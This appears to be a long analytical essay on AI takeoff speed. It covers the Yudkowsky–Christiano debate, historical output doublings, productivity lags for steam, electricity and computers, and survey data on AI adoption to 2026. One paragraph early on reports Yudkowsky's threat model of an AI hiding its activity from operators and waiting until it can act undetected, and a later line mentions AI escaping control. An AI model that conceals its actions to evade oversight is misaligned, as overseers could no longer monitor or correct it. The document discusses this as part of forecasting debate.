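Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to be fatal whether it arrives quickly or slowly, so their main argument doesn't depend on whether useful systems must come first. Thresholds matter to them mostly as a reason to act early.

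### Why growth might stay ordinary until the end

Useful AI could come years before transformative AI without noticeably changing world output. Yudkowsky expects this, partly because output is the sum of so many things. Production passes through many stages, and a large improvement at one stage runs into bottlenecks at the next. The law is another obstacle. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the delay is in getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour saves almost no time. Perfect machine translation wouldn't let people work in countries that refuse them visas.

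Yudkowsky also thinks that nearly finished technology can be nearly worthless. A car that drives itself well in 99 per cent of situations still needs a driver on ordinary roads. Somebody could build a new city that allowed only such cars, but planning laws make new cities rare.

Christiano replied that AI could help make factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Some governments might obstruct all of it, but he thought it unlikely that every government would. His answer is good over decades, when one permissive country could pull ahead and others could copy it, but Yudkowsky's point is stronger over three or four years because even a willing country needs time to build.

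An AI might also hold back deliberately. Yudkowsky argues that an AI able to hide 95 per cent of its activity would do nothing suspicious, because its operators would still catch it, while one sure of hiding everything would act. Growth would then look ordinary until the AI struck. This could conceal the last stage before transformative AI, but not the earlier years of systems too weak to plan such a thing.

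After hours of discussion, Christiano concluded that Yudkowsky thought someone might come from nowhere with an AI that ended the world, but didn't expect anyone to do so with a hugely profitable one. This made it hard to find anything to bet on. Both expected steady growth for the time being but disagreed about how it would end.

### World output since 10,000 BC

AI Impacts checked whether past growth in the world economy had ever failed Christiano's doubling test. It used estimates of world output from Wikipedia, most of which came from the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date, the researchers calculated how long output had taken to double, then looked for an earlier, complete doubling that had taken no more than four times as long.

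Two doublings of output appear to fail the test, which requires an earlier doubling that took no more than four times as long. Output doubled in the thousand years from 4000 to 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also seems to have doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, roughly when farming began, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. A third doubling, in the three centuries after 1300, passes because an earlier one had ended by 1200. Some of the growth after 1300 was also recovery, since output had fallen between 1100 and 1300.

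The ancient figures are very weak evidence. Nobody recorded output in 10,000 BC, and the early estimates appear to rest largely on guesses about population and an assumption that output per person hardly changed. The records are so sparse that AI Impacts had to judge the older case by extrapolation. Output had taken 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, and at that pace the $1.8 billion of growth needed for it to double would take 45,000 years. AI Impacts also warned in a May 2020 note on its spreadsheet that the spreadsheet was "temporarily wrong".

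Christiano had chosen the factor of four so that a fast takeoff would be more abrupt than anything in history. When a critic raised the AI Impacts result, he conceded that he had probably been wrong about that, but he distrusted the numbers and expected later revisions to make them less extreme. If the estimates are roughly right, then of the two transitions used to define transformative AI, the agricultural revolution failed the test and the industrial revolution passed it. Two cases are too few to estimate a probability, but they make it hard to call a fast takeoff unprecedented.

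### The evidence to December 2026

Useful AI systems came before transformative ones, and they sell widely. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of about $105 billion a year is strong evidence against the idea that AI earns little until it can do everything. Revenue also came faster than Christiano expected. In 2021 he guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, would reach under $10 million a year and then double annually. He later estimated that general-purpose AI systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023. Revenue has therefore grown roughly a hundredfold in three years, while annual doubling would have given a factor of eight.

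Today's AI market is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it might seem. In 2021 he said he would be only mildly surprised if AI was a big business ten years later without being AGI, and he imagined AI companions as a hundred-billion-dollar industry. If he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he said, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as Codex. Christiano thought AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year just by absorbing money that technology companies already spent on research. By both men's accounts, the market has not yet reached the size at which their views clearly differ.

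Christiano expected trillions of dollars of investment in AI, and probably trillions in revenue, before the most extreme change. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. If AI revenue passes a trillion dollars a year while people are still firmly in charge, Yudkowsky will have been wrong on a point that mattered to him.

World output has not accelerated, but this is little evidence for either side. Yudkowsky predicted ordinary growth until the end, and Christiano expected AI to have a large effect on total output only fairly close to the end. Christiano also predicted that world output would grow by 10 per cent in some year before any catastrophe, which hasn't happened yet. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario, provided that AI was clearly the cause and the economy wasn't just recovering from a pandemic.

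Steady technical progress can count as "fast" under the doubling test, and this is more likely the quicker AI improves, because firms have less time to put each model to work. Suppose AI doubles world output during 2031. For this not to count as "fast", output would first have to double between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030, so growth would have to jump to an average of 19 per cent a year starting next month.

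Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found one question to bet on, which was whether AI would soon win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought this a little more likely than Christiano did, and Alexander advised readers to move slightly towards Yudkowsky's view if it happened. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The result suggests that Christiano underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but it has little bearing on whether useful AI transforms the economy before stronger AI arrives.

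### Whether language models are early versions of the real thing

How much anyone should learn from the AI boom depends on whether today's language models belong to the same family as transformative AI. Christiano thinks they do, and once estimated how far the boom should shift people's views. Suppose a sudden takeoff is equally likely to begin in each of the six tenfold steps in annual AI revenue between $10 million and $10 trillion. Revenue of $100 billion means that four steps have passed without a takeoff. Someone who expected a sudden takeoff in that range would have seen a one-third chance of getting this far without one, while someone who held the gradual view would have expected to get this far. The evidence therefore favours the gradual view by three to one, and a person who began 90 per cent sure of a sudden takeoff should now be about 75 per cent sure.

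Critics reject the starting assumption. One replied that a theory about AGI doesn't predict sales of software that isn't AGI, just as conservation of energy doesn't predict how fast tritium decays. The critic added that everyone knew translation alone was a market of tens of billions of dollars and that machines could take some of it. On this view, language models recombine existing ideas, while transformative AI would have to keep producing new ones and correcting its own mistakes. Revenue from the first kind of system would then be no guide to when the second will arrive.

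Christiano answered that anyone who predicts a sudden takeoff is also predicting that weaker systems won't transform the world first, whatever they call those systems. He wanted critics to list the tasks language models would never be able to do. Without such a list, they can decide after each new achievement that it didn't need real intelligence. That is a fair demand, and the version of the distinction based on new ideas has become harder to defend as AI has moved well beyond olympiad problems.

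The critics have a point about measurement. Language models have improved smoothly at predicting the next word, but it was hard to predict from that score when they would become able to do particular kinds of work. Alexander illustrates the problem with an imaginary AI whose intelligence triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Christiano offered to make his predictions in jobs or dollars instead, which avoids the problem for anything people buy, but not for abilities that nobody is selling, such as designing a weapon or escaping control. Yudkowsky cares most about those abilities.

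If Christiano is right about language models, forecasters can estimate the time left before transformative AI from how fast the models improve and how quickly people adopt them. But if his critics are right, transformative AI will come from a different technology, and it could arrive with little sign of it in either trend.

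## How long steam, electricity and computers took to raise productivity

If transformative AI grows out of systems already on sale, how quickly people adopt them will partly determine when the economy changes. Three earlier technologies show how slow adoption can be. Steam had its greatest effect on British productivity 80 to 100 years after James Watt patented his engine. American factories became much more productive about 40 years after the first power stations opened, and American productivity growth picked up about 25 years after the invention of the microprocessor.

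| Stage | Steam (Britain) | Electricity (American factories) | Computers (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | Watt's patent, 1769 | Edison's lamp and power station, 1879–82 | Microprocessor, 1971 |
| First usable product | Newcomen's mine engines, at work by 1760 | Motors of more than one horsepower, 1885 | Mass-market personal computers, 1977 |
| Wide use | Level with water power, 1830 | Over half of factory power, 1919 | Over half of workers, by 2003 |
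| Clear effect on productivity | From 1830, with a peak in 1850–70 | 1919–29 | 1996–2001 |

Steam is out of sequence because a useful engine existed before the famous one. The dates for electricity and computers are also less firm than they look, and choosing different dates changes the lags a great deal.

### Steam

In 1760 British steam engines supplied about 5,000 horsepower, mostly to pump water out of mines, while water wheels supplied 70,000. Steam power did not match water power until 1830, when each supplied 160,000 horsepower and steam engines made up about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital. By 1870 steam supplied nine times as much power as water. Even then, mining and cotton mills used almost half of the steam power, and farms and most services hardly used any.

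Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much all this added to British output per worker. The method, growth accounting, starts from a simple equation:

growth in productivity = growth in output − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share of income × growth in labour)

Total factor productivity growth is the growth in output that extra machines and workers can't explain. Economists estimate how much one kind of machine adds to growth in output per worker by multiplying the growth in those machines per worker by their share of national income. A technology that starts from almost nothing can therefore spread quickly for decades and barely affect the national total. Between 1760 and 1800, steam power per worker grew by 4.3 per cent a year, but steam engines earned only about 0.1 per cent of national income, so they added about 0.004 percentage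 points a year to growth in output per worker. Between 1850 and 1870, steam power per worker grew by 5.2 per cent a year and the engines' share of income was 1.2 per cent, so their contribution was about fifteen times as large.

Crafts then added the gains from cheaper steam power and from railways. In total, steam contributed 0.01 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker before 1800, 0.02 from 1800 to 1830, 0.20 from 1830 to 1850 and 0.38 from 1850 to 1870. Its contribution then fell to 0.21. Railways accounted for more than two-thirds of the 0.38 points.

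Much of the delay came from the steam engine itself, which became efficient only gradually. To do the same work, engines burned 30 pounds of coal before Watt, 12.5 with Watt's design, 5 with the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 by the early twentieth. High-pressure engines needed better boilers. Cornish tin mines adopted them early because coal was very expensive there, but they were not economical in textile mills until the Lancashire boiler appeared in the early 1840s. Steam power cost a Manchester mill about £20 per horsepower a year in both 1800 and 1830, and £8 by 1870. In 1820, water power was often still cheaper than steam, which gave mill owners good reason to keep their water wheels.

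Crafts put the lag between Watt's engine and steam's peak effect on productivity at about 80 years. The published version of the paper, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), put it at about 100 years. Both figures fit a peak that lasted from 1850 to 1870, so an estimated lag can change by twenty years without any change in the evidence.

### Electricity

Thomas Edison's company began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery a year later, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). The first reliable motors of more than one horsepower went on sale in 1885. In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the power driving American factory machinery. Their share reached 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929.

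David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, found that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth was faster than in the previous decade in 13 of 14 major industry groups. An invention in cars or chemicals alone would not have produced such widespread gains, so David and Wright looked for causes that affected nearly all factories.

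Electricity was one cause of the productivity surge. Output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that had electrified most, and the link became stronger during the 1920s. The other cause they identify is the end of mass immigration from Europe, which war interrupted in 1914 and Congress then blocked. After 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70 per cent more, relative to other prices, than it had ten years earlier. Employers kept workers longer, chose them more carefully and had better reason to reorganise their work. Without the war and the new laws, the surge might have been smaller or come at another time, so the 40-year delay did not depend on electricity alone.

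### One factory, from a shaft to many motors

An imaginary machine shop, based on Devine's history of factory power, illustrates the change from steam to electric power. In 1880 the shop has four floors and one steam engine. The engine turns a steel shaft about three inches thick, which hangs from the ceiling and runs the length of the building. Leather belts pass through holes in the floors to turn shafts upstairs, and other belts connect the shafts to the machines. Each machine has to stand in a row parallel to a shaft, so a casting might go upstairs for drilling, down for planing and up again for polishing. The shafts turn all day even if only one lathe is in use, and a fault in the engine stops all work. In shops like this, turning the shafts took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power.

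In the 1890s, factory owners who adopted electricity replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left everything else alone. This made sense if a distant waterfall could supply cheap power, but it didn't change the work itself. One shoe factory in Maine still ran this way in 1962.

Around 1900 some factories adopted group drive, in which several motors each turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady did this with 43 motors and about a mile of shafting. A factory with group drive could switch off a department that had no work, and its coal bill fell by 20 to 25 per cent. But fuel for power was only 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of making a product, so even the largest of these savings lowered total cost by only about 0.75 per cent. Judging by these savings, someone in 1900 could reasonably have considered electricity a minor improvement.

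The last step, unit drive, puts a motor on every machine. This can look worse than sharing motors between machines, because it requires five to seven times as much total motor capacity. Each motor must be able to handle its machine's maximum load, whereas a motor that drives ten machines only needs enough capacity for their average load, since they rarely all run at full load at once.

When each machine has its own motor, the owner can put the machines anywhere. They can stand in the order the work needs them, so parts move steadily in one direction. With no shafts overhead, a travelling crane can lift heavy pieces, daylight can come through the roof, and oil no longer drips from the ceiling. If a motor fails, only one machine stops. At an engineering meeting in 1901, Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarised reports of 20 to 30 per cent more output, or more, from the same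 floor space, machines and workers. Firms that were proud of their results probably supplied many of those reports, so the typical gain may have been smaller. But 20 to 30 per cent more output lowers the cost of labour and capital in each item by 17 to 23 per cent, and the saving on coal is trivial by comparison. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed the motors even if they had used several times as much power.

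The four-storey shop can't capture most of this gain. Work still has to move between floors, the ceilings get in the way of the crane, and the thick walls were built to support shafts that are no longer there. To capture it, the owner needs a long single-storey building, which is also lighter and cheaper to build because nothing heavy hangs from the roof.

The old building still works, however, and its owner has already paid for it. Suppose it can produce an item for $100 in running costs, while a new electric plant could do so for $80 plus $30 to cover the building and machines. The owner keeps the old plant because $100 is less than $110. A newcomer would have to spend about $30 an item on the building and machines for either kind of plant, so the newcomer compares $130 with $110 and builds the electric one. Electricity then spreads only as fast as firms open new factories and abandon old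 ones, even if every engineer agrees that the electric design is better. David and Wright attribute most of the delay before the 1920s to this problem. The investment boom of that decade gave firms a reason to build new plants.

### Complementary inventions

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg attribute the delay to the fact that a general-purpose technology is rarely a finished solution, and other people still have to invent the things that make it useful. They call the relationship between the technology and those inventions "innovational complementarities". For example, better motors encourage new machines, and each new use gives motor makers a bigger market and more reason to improve their motors.

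Adoption can stall when two groups each depend on the other to change first. In 1901 toolmakers still designed most of their machines to run from a belt, and some of these worked only slightly better with a motor attached. Toolmakers had little reason to redesign lathes for factories without electricity, and factories had less reason to electrify while the lathes were unsuitable. By 1904 several of the largest makers had adapted 30 per cent of their lathes for individual motors. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as only a trend.

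Power companies faced a similar difficulty, because large steam turbines made electricity much cheaper only if a company had enough customers to keep them running. In 1905 Detroit Edison lent manufacturers motors and did the engineering for free to create that demand. *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that the real price of electricity fell by only 1.3 per cent a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8 per cent a year over the next decade and by 10 per cent a year from 1912 to 1920.

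Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that markets will tend to produce too little of this innovation, and too late. An inventor who improves motors also makes toolmakers and factory owners richer, but can't charge them for the full gain. Toolmakers face the same problem, so no single company has a strong enough reason to pay for the whole system.

Steam fits this account less well in its early decades. British factories could replace a water wheel with a steam engine without changing their layout, since both turned the same shafts. Inventors had also developed the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power. The most important complementary invention was the railway, which began in earnest with the Liverpool and Manchester line of 1830. By 1855 Britain had invested the equivalent of 30 per cent of a year's output in railways. That investment came more than sixty years after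 Watt's patent and accounted for most of steam's effect at its peak.

### Solow's paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) reports from census surveys that a quarter of employed Americans used a computer at work by 1984, seven years after the first mass-market machines. Yet American total factor productivity growth fell from about 1.4 per cent a year between 1929 and 1966 to 0.04 per cent a year between 1966 and 1989, according to David's figures.

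Economists offered three explanations. First, statisticians might be failing to count what computers produced. For example, customers benefit when an airline takes bookings at any hour, but this hardly affects measured output. Second, enthusiasts might have oversold computers, which were still a small part of the country's equipment. Third, the gains might be real but slow to come. David argued for this third explanation in his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer", and still held that view after ten more years of evidence.

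David bases his comparison of computers with electric motors partly on how little computing businesses did. Computers provided about 0.6 per cent of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and 13.8 per cent in 1990. By that measure, computers in the late 1980s had spread about as far as electric motors had in factories in 1900, when no one should have expected the motors to produce a surge in productivity.

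There is also a mathematical reason why a cost-saving technology raises productivity growth most after it has passed the halfway mark. If it spreads along an S-shaped curve, the number of firms switching each year peaks at 50 per cent adoption. But average costs are still falling at that point, so slightly fewer switches just afterwards can produce a larger percentage improvement. For a technology that halves costs, the effect peaks when about 59 per cent of production has switched. American factories passed the halfway mark in electrification around 1919, just before their productivity surged. The close match may be luck, because the calculation assumes, unrealistically, that every firm gains equally and at once.

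David also describes how offices used computers. In the 1970s companies had begun to buy computers built for particular jobs, such as producing contracts or running a newspaper. Personal computers replaced most of these in the 1980s because they were more flexible. Office workers could now produce good-looking reports and slides, but few companies reorganised whole departments around the new machines. Many used them as terminals for an old mainframe, much as factories with group drive had kept their shafts. Even writing a business letter came to involve style sheets, file servers and technical support.

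Productivity growth then revived. Crafts reproduces this breakdown of it by the Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, in percentage points a year for American businesses outside farming.

| Source of growth in output per hour | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computers, software and telecoms equipment per worker | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| More efficient production of that equipment | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
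| Other equipment and buildings | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| All other gains in efficiency | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Total | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

Growth rose by 0.89 points between the early and late 1990s, and the two computer-related lines rose by 0.92, so information technology accounts for the whole revival. But these figures only partly support David's explanation, because gains from reorganising companies around computers, as factories had reorganised around motors, should appear in the line for all other efficiency, and that line fell. Much of the revival came from companies buying more computers and manufacturers making them more cheaply.

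The same table gives reason to doubt the paradox. Information technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour between 1974 and 1990, half of the total and more than steam contributed in any period. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, applied the same method to steam, electricity and computers and concluded that the computer's contribution was already fairly large before 1995. By historical standards, it was odd to expect so much so soon. Productivity growth in the 1980s was poor because other sources of growth had weakened.

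However, growth accounting can't settle this by itself. It assumes that each computer adds as much to output as it earns for its owner, then sums those contributions. If businesses wasted half their spending on useless machines, the method would still count a normal return on them. Crafts also warns that it can't show how fast the economy would have grown without the technology, because the money spent on it would have gone into something else.

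### The productivity J-curve

When companies spend money and time on reorganising, statisticians mostly don't count it as investment. Measured productivity therefore falls while firms are investing and later rises above its starting point, a pattern the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the "productivity J-curve".

A firm with 100 workers might make $10 million of goods a year. It buys computers, and ten workers spend the next two years redesigning procedures, sorting out old records and training colleagues instead of making goods. Sales fall to $9 million a year. Statisticians count the same number of workers and fewer goods, so they record a 10 per cent fall in productivity. But if the ten workers' work is worth as much as the lost sales, the firm has also produced $1 million of assets each year, and its true output is still $10 million.

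In the third year everyone returns to making goods, and sales reach $10.4 million. Statisticians now record a rise of nearly 16 per cent in one year. This is too generous, because the firm is using $2 million of procedures that nobody has counted as capital. If such an investment normally earns 10 per cent, then $200,000 of the additional $400,000 is simply its return. Only the remaining $200,000 is a genuine gain in productivity. (The example leaves out the computers themselves, which statisticians do count.)

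| Year | Sales | Uncounted investment | Measured productivity | Corrected productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10.0 million | none | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | $10.4 million | none | 104 | 102 |

Uncounted investment causes two opposite errors in growth accounting. Leaving the investment out of output makes productivity growth look too low, and leaving the resulting capital out of inputs makes it look too high. Investment comes first, so measured growth is too low at the start. It is correct again once the uncounted investment and the uncounted capital have both stopped growing. This could explain why other gains in efficiency looked weak in the late 1990s, just as companies were spending heavily on new systems.

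Computers do seem to have followed such a path. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*, describes a cross-industry analysis by Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs. Peng found that investment in information technology slightly reduced productivity growth for four years and had no clear benefit until the eighth. The benefit peaked in the twelfth year at about 0.6 percentage points. She estimates that each dollar spent on hardware needed at least $1.70 of other investment, in software, data systems and reorganisation. Spending on reorganisation began to rise rapidly only in the mid-1990s. The industries that gained most were those that had spent most on redesigning work, not the first to buy computers.

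Some of the early dip in productivity may be a real loss, though, rather than a measurement error. Companies try systems that fail, and they run old and new equipment side by side. In the model in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, each new general-purpose technology leads people to put resources into complementary inputs, and output grows slowly or even falls until enough of these exist. Expensive chips also held computers back in the 1980s, and the internet was little use until many people had joined it.

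The J-curve can also be used to excuse a poor technology, because disappointing early productivity figures are expected from both poor and great technologies. To tell them apart, economists need evidence of the investment itself, such as staff time spent on redesign, and evidence that the firms that invested most later did better. Peng's comparison of industries provides some evidence of the second kind for computers, although thriving industries may simply have had more money to spend on redesign.

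### Whether the lags are getting shorter

Lags of 80, 40 and 25 years look like a steady acceleration. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, economists who have studied many more technologies across many countries, also found that countries generally adopted newer inventions sooner. But they measured the time from an invention to its arrival in a country, not to its effect on productivity. Steam engines had arrived in Britain long before Watt's patent, yet at the time of the patent their main effect on productivity was still about a century away.

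Even for a single technology, the lag differs between countries. Steam overtook water as a source of power in Britain soon after 1830, but in the United States only in the 1860s. American manufacturers knew about the steam engine, but in most places it became cheaper than water power only in the 1850s.

The acceleration is harder to see when the starting dates are consistent. One convention measures the lag from the year a technology reached a 1 per cent share in the median industry, which was 1894 for electricity and 1971 for computers. Productivity began to surge in American factories in 1919, and national productivity growth revived in 1996, so the lag is 25 years in both cases.

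Esposito and Zhang find that the time from breakthrough to first usable product fell from fourteen years for electricity to six for computers. They get fourteen by treating the Niagara Falls transmission line, opened in 1896, as electricity's first usable product. But 250 electric motors of a type introduced in 1885 were running in American cities by late 1886. If those motors count as a usable product, electricity took about as long as computers, or less.

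Comparisons of how fast electric motors and computers spread are also inconclusive. David estimates that motors took 25 years to go from 0.5 to 38 per cent of factory power, while computers took about 18 years to make the same progress as a share of equipment services. But only the computer figures allow for improvements in quality. If we count only the motors that drove individual machines and tools, the motors' share grew by 26.2 per cent a year between 1899 and 1914, while the computers' share grew by 26.4 per cent a year between 1979 and 1997. So close a match is probably a coincidence, as David says, but it makes it hard to dismiss the older case on the ground that computers spread far faster.

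Computers probably took less time than steam to raise productivity, because every reasonable choice of dates gives that result. Whether they also took less time than electricity depends on the dates chosen.

### How to use these lags

A historical lag is useful for a forecast only if both start and end with the same kinds of event. For forecasting when a mass-market product will raise national productivity, the relevant computer lag is 19 years from the first personal computers or 15 from the IBM PC of 1981. The lag is 25 years if counted from the microprocessor, and more than 40 if counted from the early 1950s, when a mainframe predicted the winner of a presidential election. If ChatGPT's launch in 2022 was the equivalent of the first personal computers, the 19-year lag would put a clear rise in productivity in 2041, but Peng's eight years from the IBM PC would put the first benefits in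 2030.

The lags for steam, electricity and computers were 80, 40 and 25 years. Their mean is 48 years, which doesn't match any of the three. With so few cases, it is better to give the range and then consider which technology has most in common with the new one.

Each lag includes time spent improving the technology and time spent reorganising around it. Steam's lag was largely a wait for better engines, since mills could afford high-pressure steam only from the 1840s. In factory electrification, by contrast, a good alternating-current motor was on sale by 1892, and by 1904 most engineers expected individual motors to drive nearly all large tools, but cheap power and suitable buildings took another fifteen years or more. If a technology improves much faster than the steam engine did, the wait for improvement should be shorter. Reorganising won't necessarily take less time, unless the improvement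 lets managers leave their organisations as they are.

*Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) points out that the benefits of each technology matter as well as the costs of adopting it. Steam supplied power and the internet made communication easier, so different firms had reason to adopt each one first. Forecasters who simply apply an earlier technology's lag to AI assume that these differences don't matter. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) suggests that if computers are the best guide, AI may affect productivity sooner than steam or electricity did. That seems reasonable for office work, where much of the equipment is already in place.

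Steam, electricity and computers are also all successes. Economists study them because they changed the economy, so the record leaves out technologies that looked just as promising but never did. David stresses that productivity gains are not guaranteed, even after a long wait. It is also unclear which other technologies belong in the sample. David and Wright complain that lists of general-purpose technologies have grown to include lasers, the factory system and even chemical engineering, and each addition would change the typical lag.

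The most serious limit of this evidence is that an adoption lag measures only how long one technology took to spread or pay off, and more and better cases would not change that. The gap between broadly useful and transformative AI also depends on how soon someone invents a far stronger technology, and the history of adoption contains little information about that. An economist in 1870 could have predicted the spread of steam engines perfectly without learning that Edison would open a power station little more than a decade later, offering a better way to drive machines.

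A new technology can replace an older one before the older one has had its full effect on productivity. In the 1970s, offices bought dedicated word processors, which were good at contracts, purchase orders and insurance forms. Managers might have needed fifteen years to reorganise typing and filing around these machines, but by the mid-1980s personal computers were rapidly replacing word processors.

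## Measuring how fast AI is spreading

American workers have taken up generative AI, which produces text, images and code, about as quickly as they took up the internet and far more quickly than they took up computers. But most of them still use it for only a small part of their work. Anyone applying an earlier technology's lag to AI has to decide whether to measure how many workers use it or how much of their work they use it for, and from what date.

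### AI beside computers and the internet

Esposito and Zhang count the years since each technology's first usable product. They date computers from the mass-market machines of 1977, the internet from its commercial opening in 1995, and generative AI from GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator released in February 2019. They take the share of employed American adults who used each technology at work from surveys.

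| Years since first usable product | Computers | Internet | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | 16% (1997) | – |
| 5 | – | 26% (2000) | 33% (mid-2024) |
| 6 | – | 42% (2001) | – |
| 7 | 25% (1984) | – | 45% (second quarter of 2026) |
| 8 | – | 42% (2003) | – |
| 12 | 37% (1989) | – | – |
| 16 | 46% (1993) | – | – |
| 26 | 56% (2003) | – | – |

After seven years, AI had reached roughly the level of adoption that the internet reached in six years and computers in sixteen. The order is the same at home. Around 40 per cent of adults were using generative AI five or six years after GPT-2, and the internet had reached a similar share of households by its fifth year. Computers took 22 years to reach that share, and electric service took 26.

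Eight years after the Niagara transmission line opened, electric motors supplied only a tenth of American factory power. That figure measures how much of the work electricity did, while counts of AI users include both a worker who occasionally asks a chatbot a question and a programmer who relies on it all day. Comparing these different measures makes electricity look even slower.

### Starting in 2012, 2019 or 2022

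Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) wrote in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that the internet took around five years to reach the adoption that AI reached in two. Esposito and Zhang find that AI and the internet were about equally widespread at the same age, although both comparisons draw on research by the same survey team. The comparisons differ because the first makes sense only if AI's two years are counted from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, more than three years after GPT-2.

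A third possible starting point is November 2012, the date Esposito and Zhang give for AlexNet, an image-recognition program they treat as the breakthrough behind modern AI. Each of these dates has a counterpart in the history of computers.

| Start of the count | AI: years to reach 45% of workers | Computers: years to reach 46% |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough (AlexNet, 2012; microprocessor, 1971) | 13.5 | 22 |
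| First usable product (GPT-2, 2019; first mass-market computers, 1977) | 7 | 16 |
| Mass standard (ChatGPT, 2022; IBM PC, 1981) | 3.5 | 12 |

AI took about nine fewer years to spread than computers in every row, because both technologies took six years to get from breakthrough to product and about four more to reach a mass standard. But AI spread 1.6 times as fast as computers if the count starts with the breakthrough, and 3.4 times as fast if it starts with the mass standard.

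Comparing start dates from different rows can change the result greatly. Counting computers from 1977 and AI from 2022 makes AI appear to spread more than four times as fast as computers, while counting computers from the IBM PC and AI from AlexNet makes it appear slightly slower.

The best start date for measuring AI's spread is probably between 2019 and 2022. Starting in 2019, with GPT-2, favors computers in the comparison, because shops sold the computers of 1977 but OpenAI never sold GPT-2. Starting in 2022, with ChatGPT, would be late, because people were already using OpenAI's coding model Codex in 2021.

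Growth rates can be compared without choosing a starting date. The share of workers using computers took five years to rise 12 points, from 25 to 37 per cent. The share using generative AI also rose 12 points, from 33 to 45 per cent, in 21 months. The share using the internet rose faster than either, from 26 to 42 per cent in about a year, but it was still 42 per cent two years later, which shows that rapid adoption can stop abruptly.

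### What counts as a firm that uses AI

The Census Bureau's fortnightly survey found that 3.7 per cent of American employers were using AI in September 2023, 10 per cent in October 2025 and 24 per cent in October 2026. About half of the last year's rise came from a change in the survey question. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) explains that the Bureau used to ask whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks. In November 2025 it began asking about "any of its business functions", which would include, for example, a bakery that uses AI only to write its advertisements. The share immediately rose to 17 per cent, so only the seven-point rise since then clearly represents growth.

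The question changed again on 19 October 2026, when the Bureau started asking businesses about "Super Intelligence or SI" because an executive order required it to use that name for AI. The Bureau explains in the question that SI used to be called AI, but some owners may still hesitate to say that they use superintelligence. A sudden change in the figures after that date may therefore not reflect a change in how much AI businesses use.

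Other surveys give much higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three surveys from late 2025. In the Census survey, 18 per cent of firms used AI. In a survey of individuals, 41 per cent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In a survey of executives, 78 per cent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

All three could be right. For example, an economy might have nine shops that employ ten people each and one company that employs 910. If only the company uses AI, and 400 of its staff use it themselves, then 10 per cent of firms use AI, 40 per cent of workers use it, and 91 per cent of workers work for a firm that does. The United States is similar. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 per cent of firms but employ 56 per cent of workers, and they are the most likely to use AI. By October 2026, 40.7 per cent of them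 used it, compared with 21 to 24 per cent of firms with fewer than 50 employees.

FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. This figure comes from the payment records of Ramp, a company that handles other companies' spending, and its customers may be unusually keen on new software. The Census figure is the best of these measures of AI's spread across American businesses. Allen considers the executives' 78 per cent a good upper bound on access to AI at work.

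### Wide but shallow use

Carollo and colleagues, at the Federal Reserve, found that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. Executives also use it lightly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69 per cent of their firms used AI, and that more than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but for an average of only 1.5 hours.

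An hour and a half is just under 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. If the 45 per cent of American workers who use AI used it for as long as these executives do, AI would be in use during about 1.7 per cent of all working hours. This estimate is rough, because executives aren't typical workers. In November 2025, only 12 per cent of workers had used generative AI every day of the previous week, less than a third of the share who used it at all.

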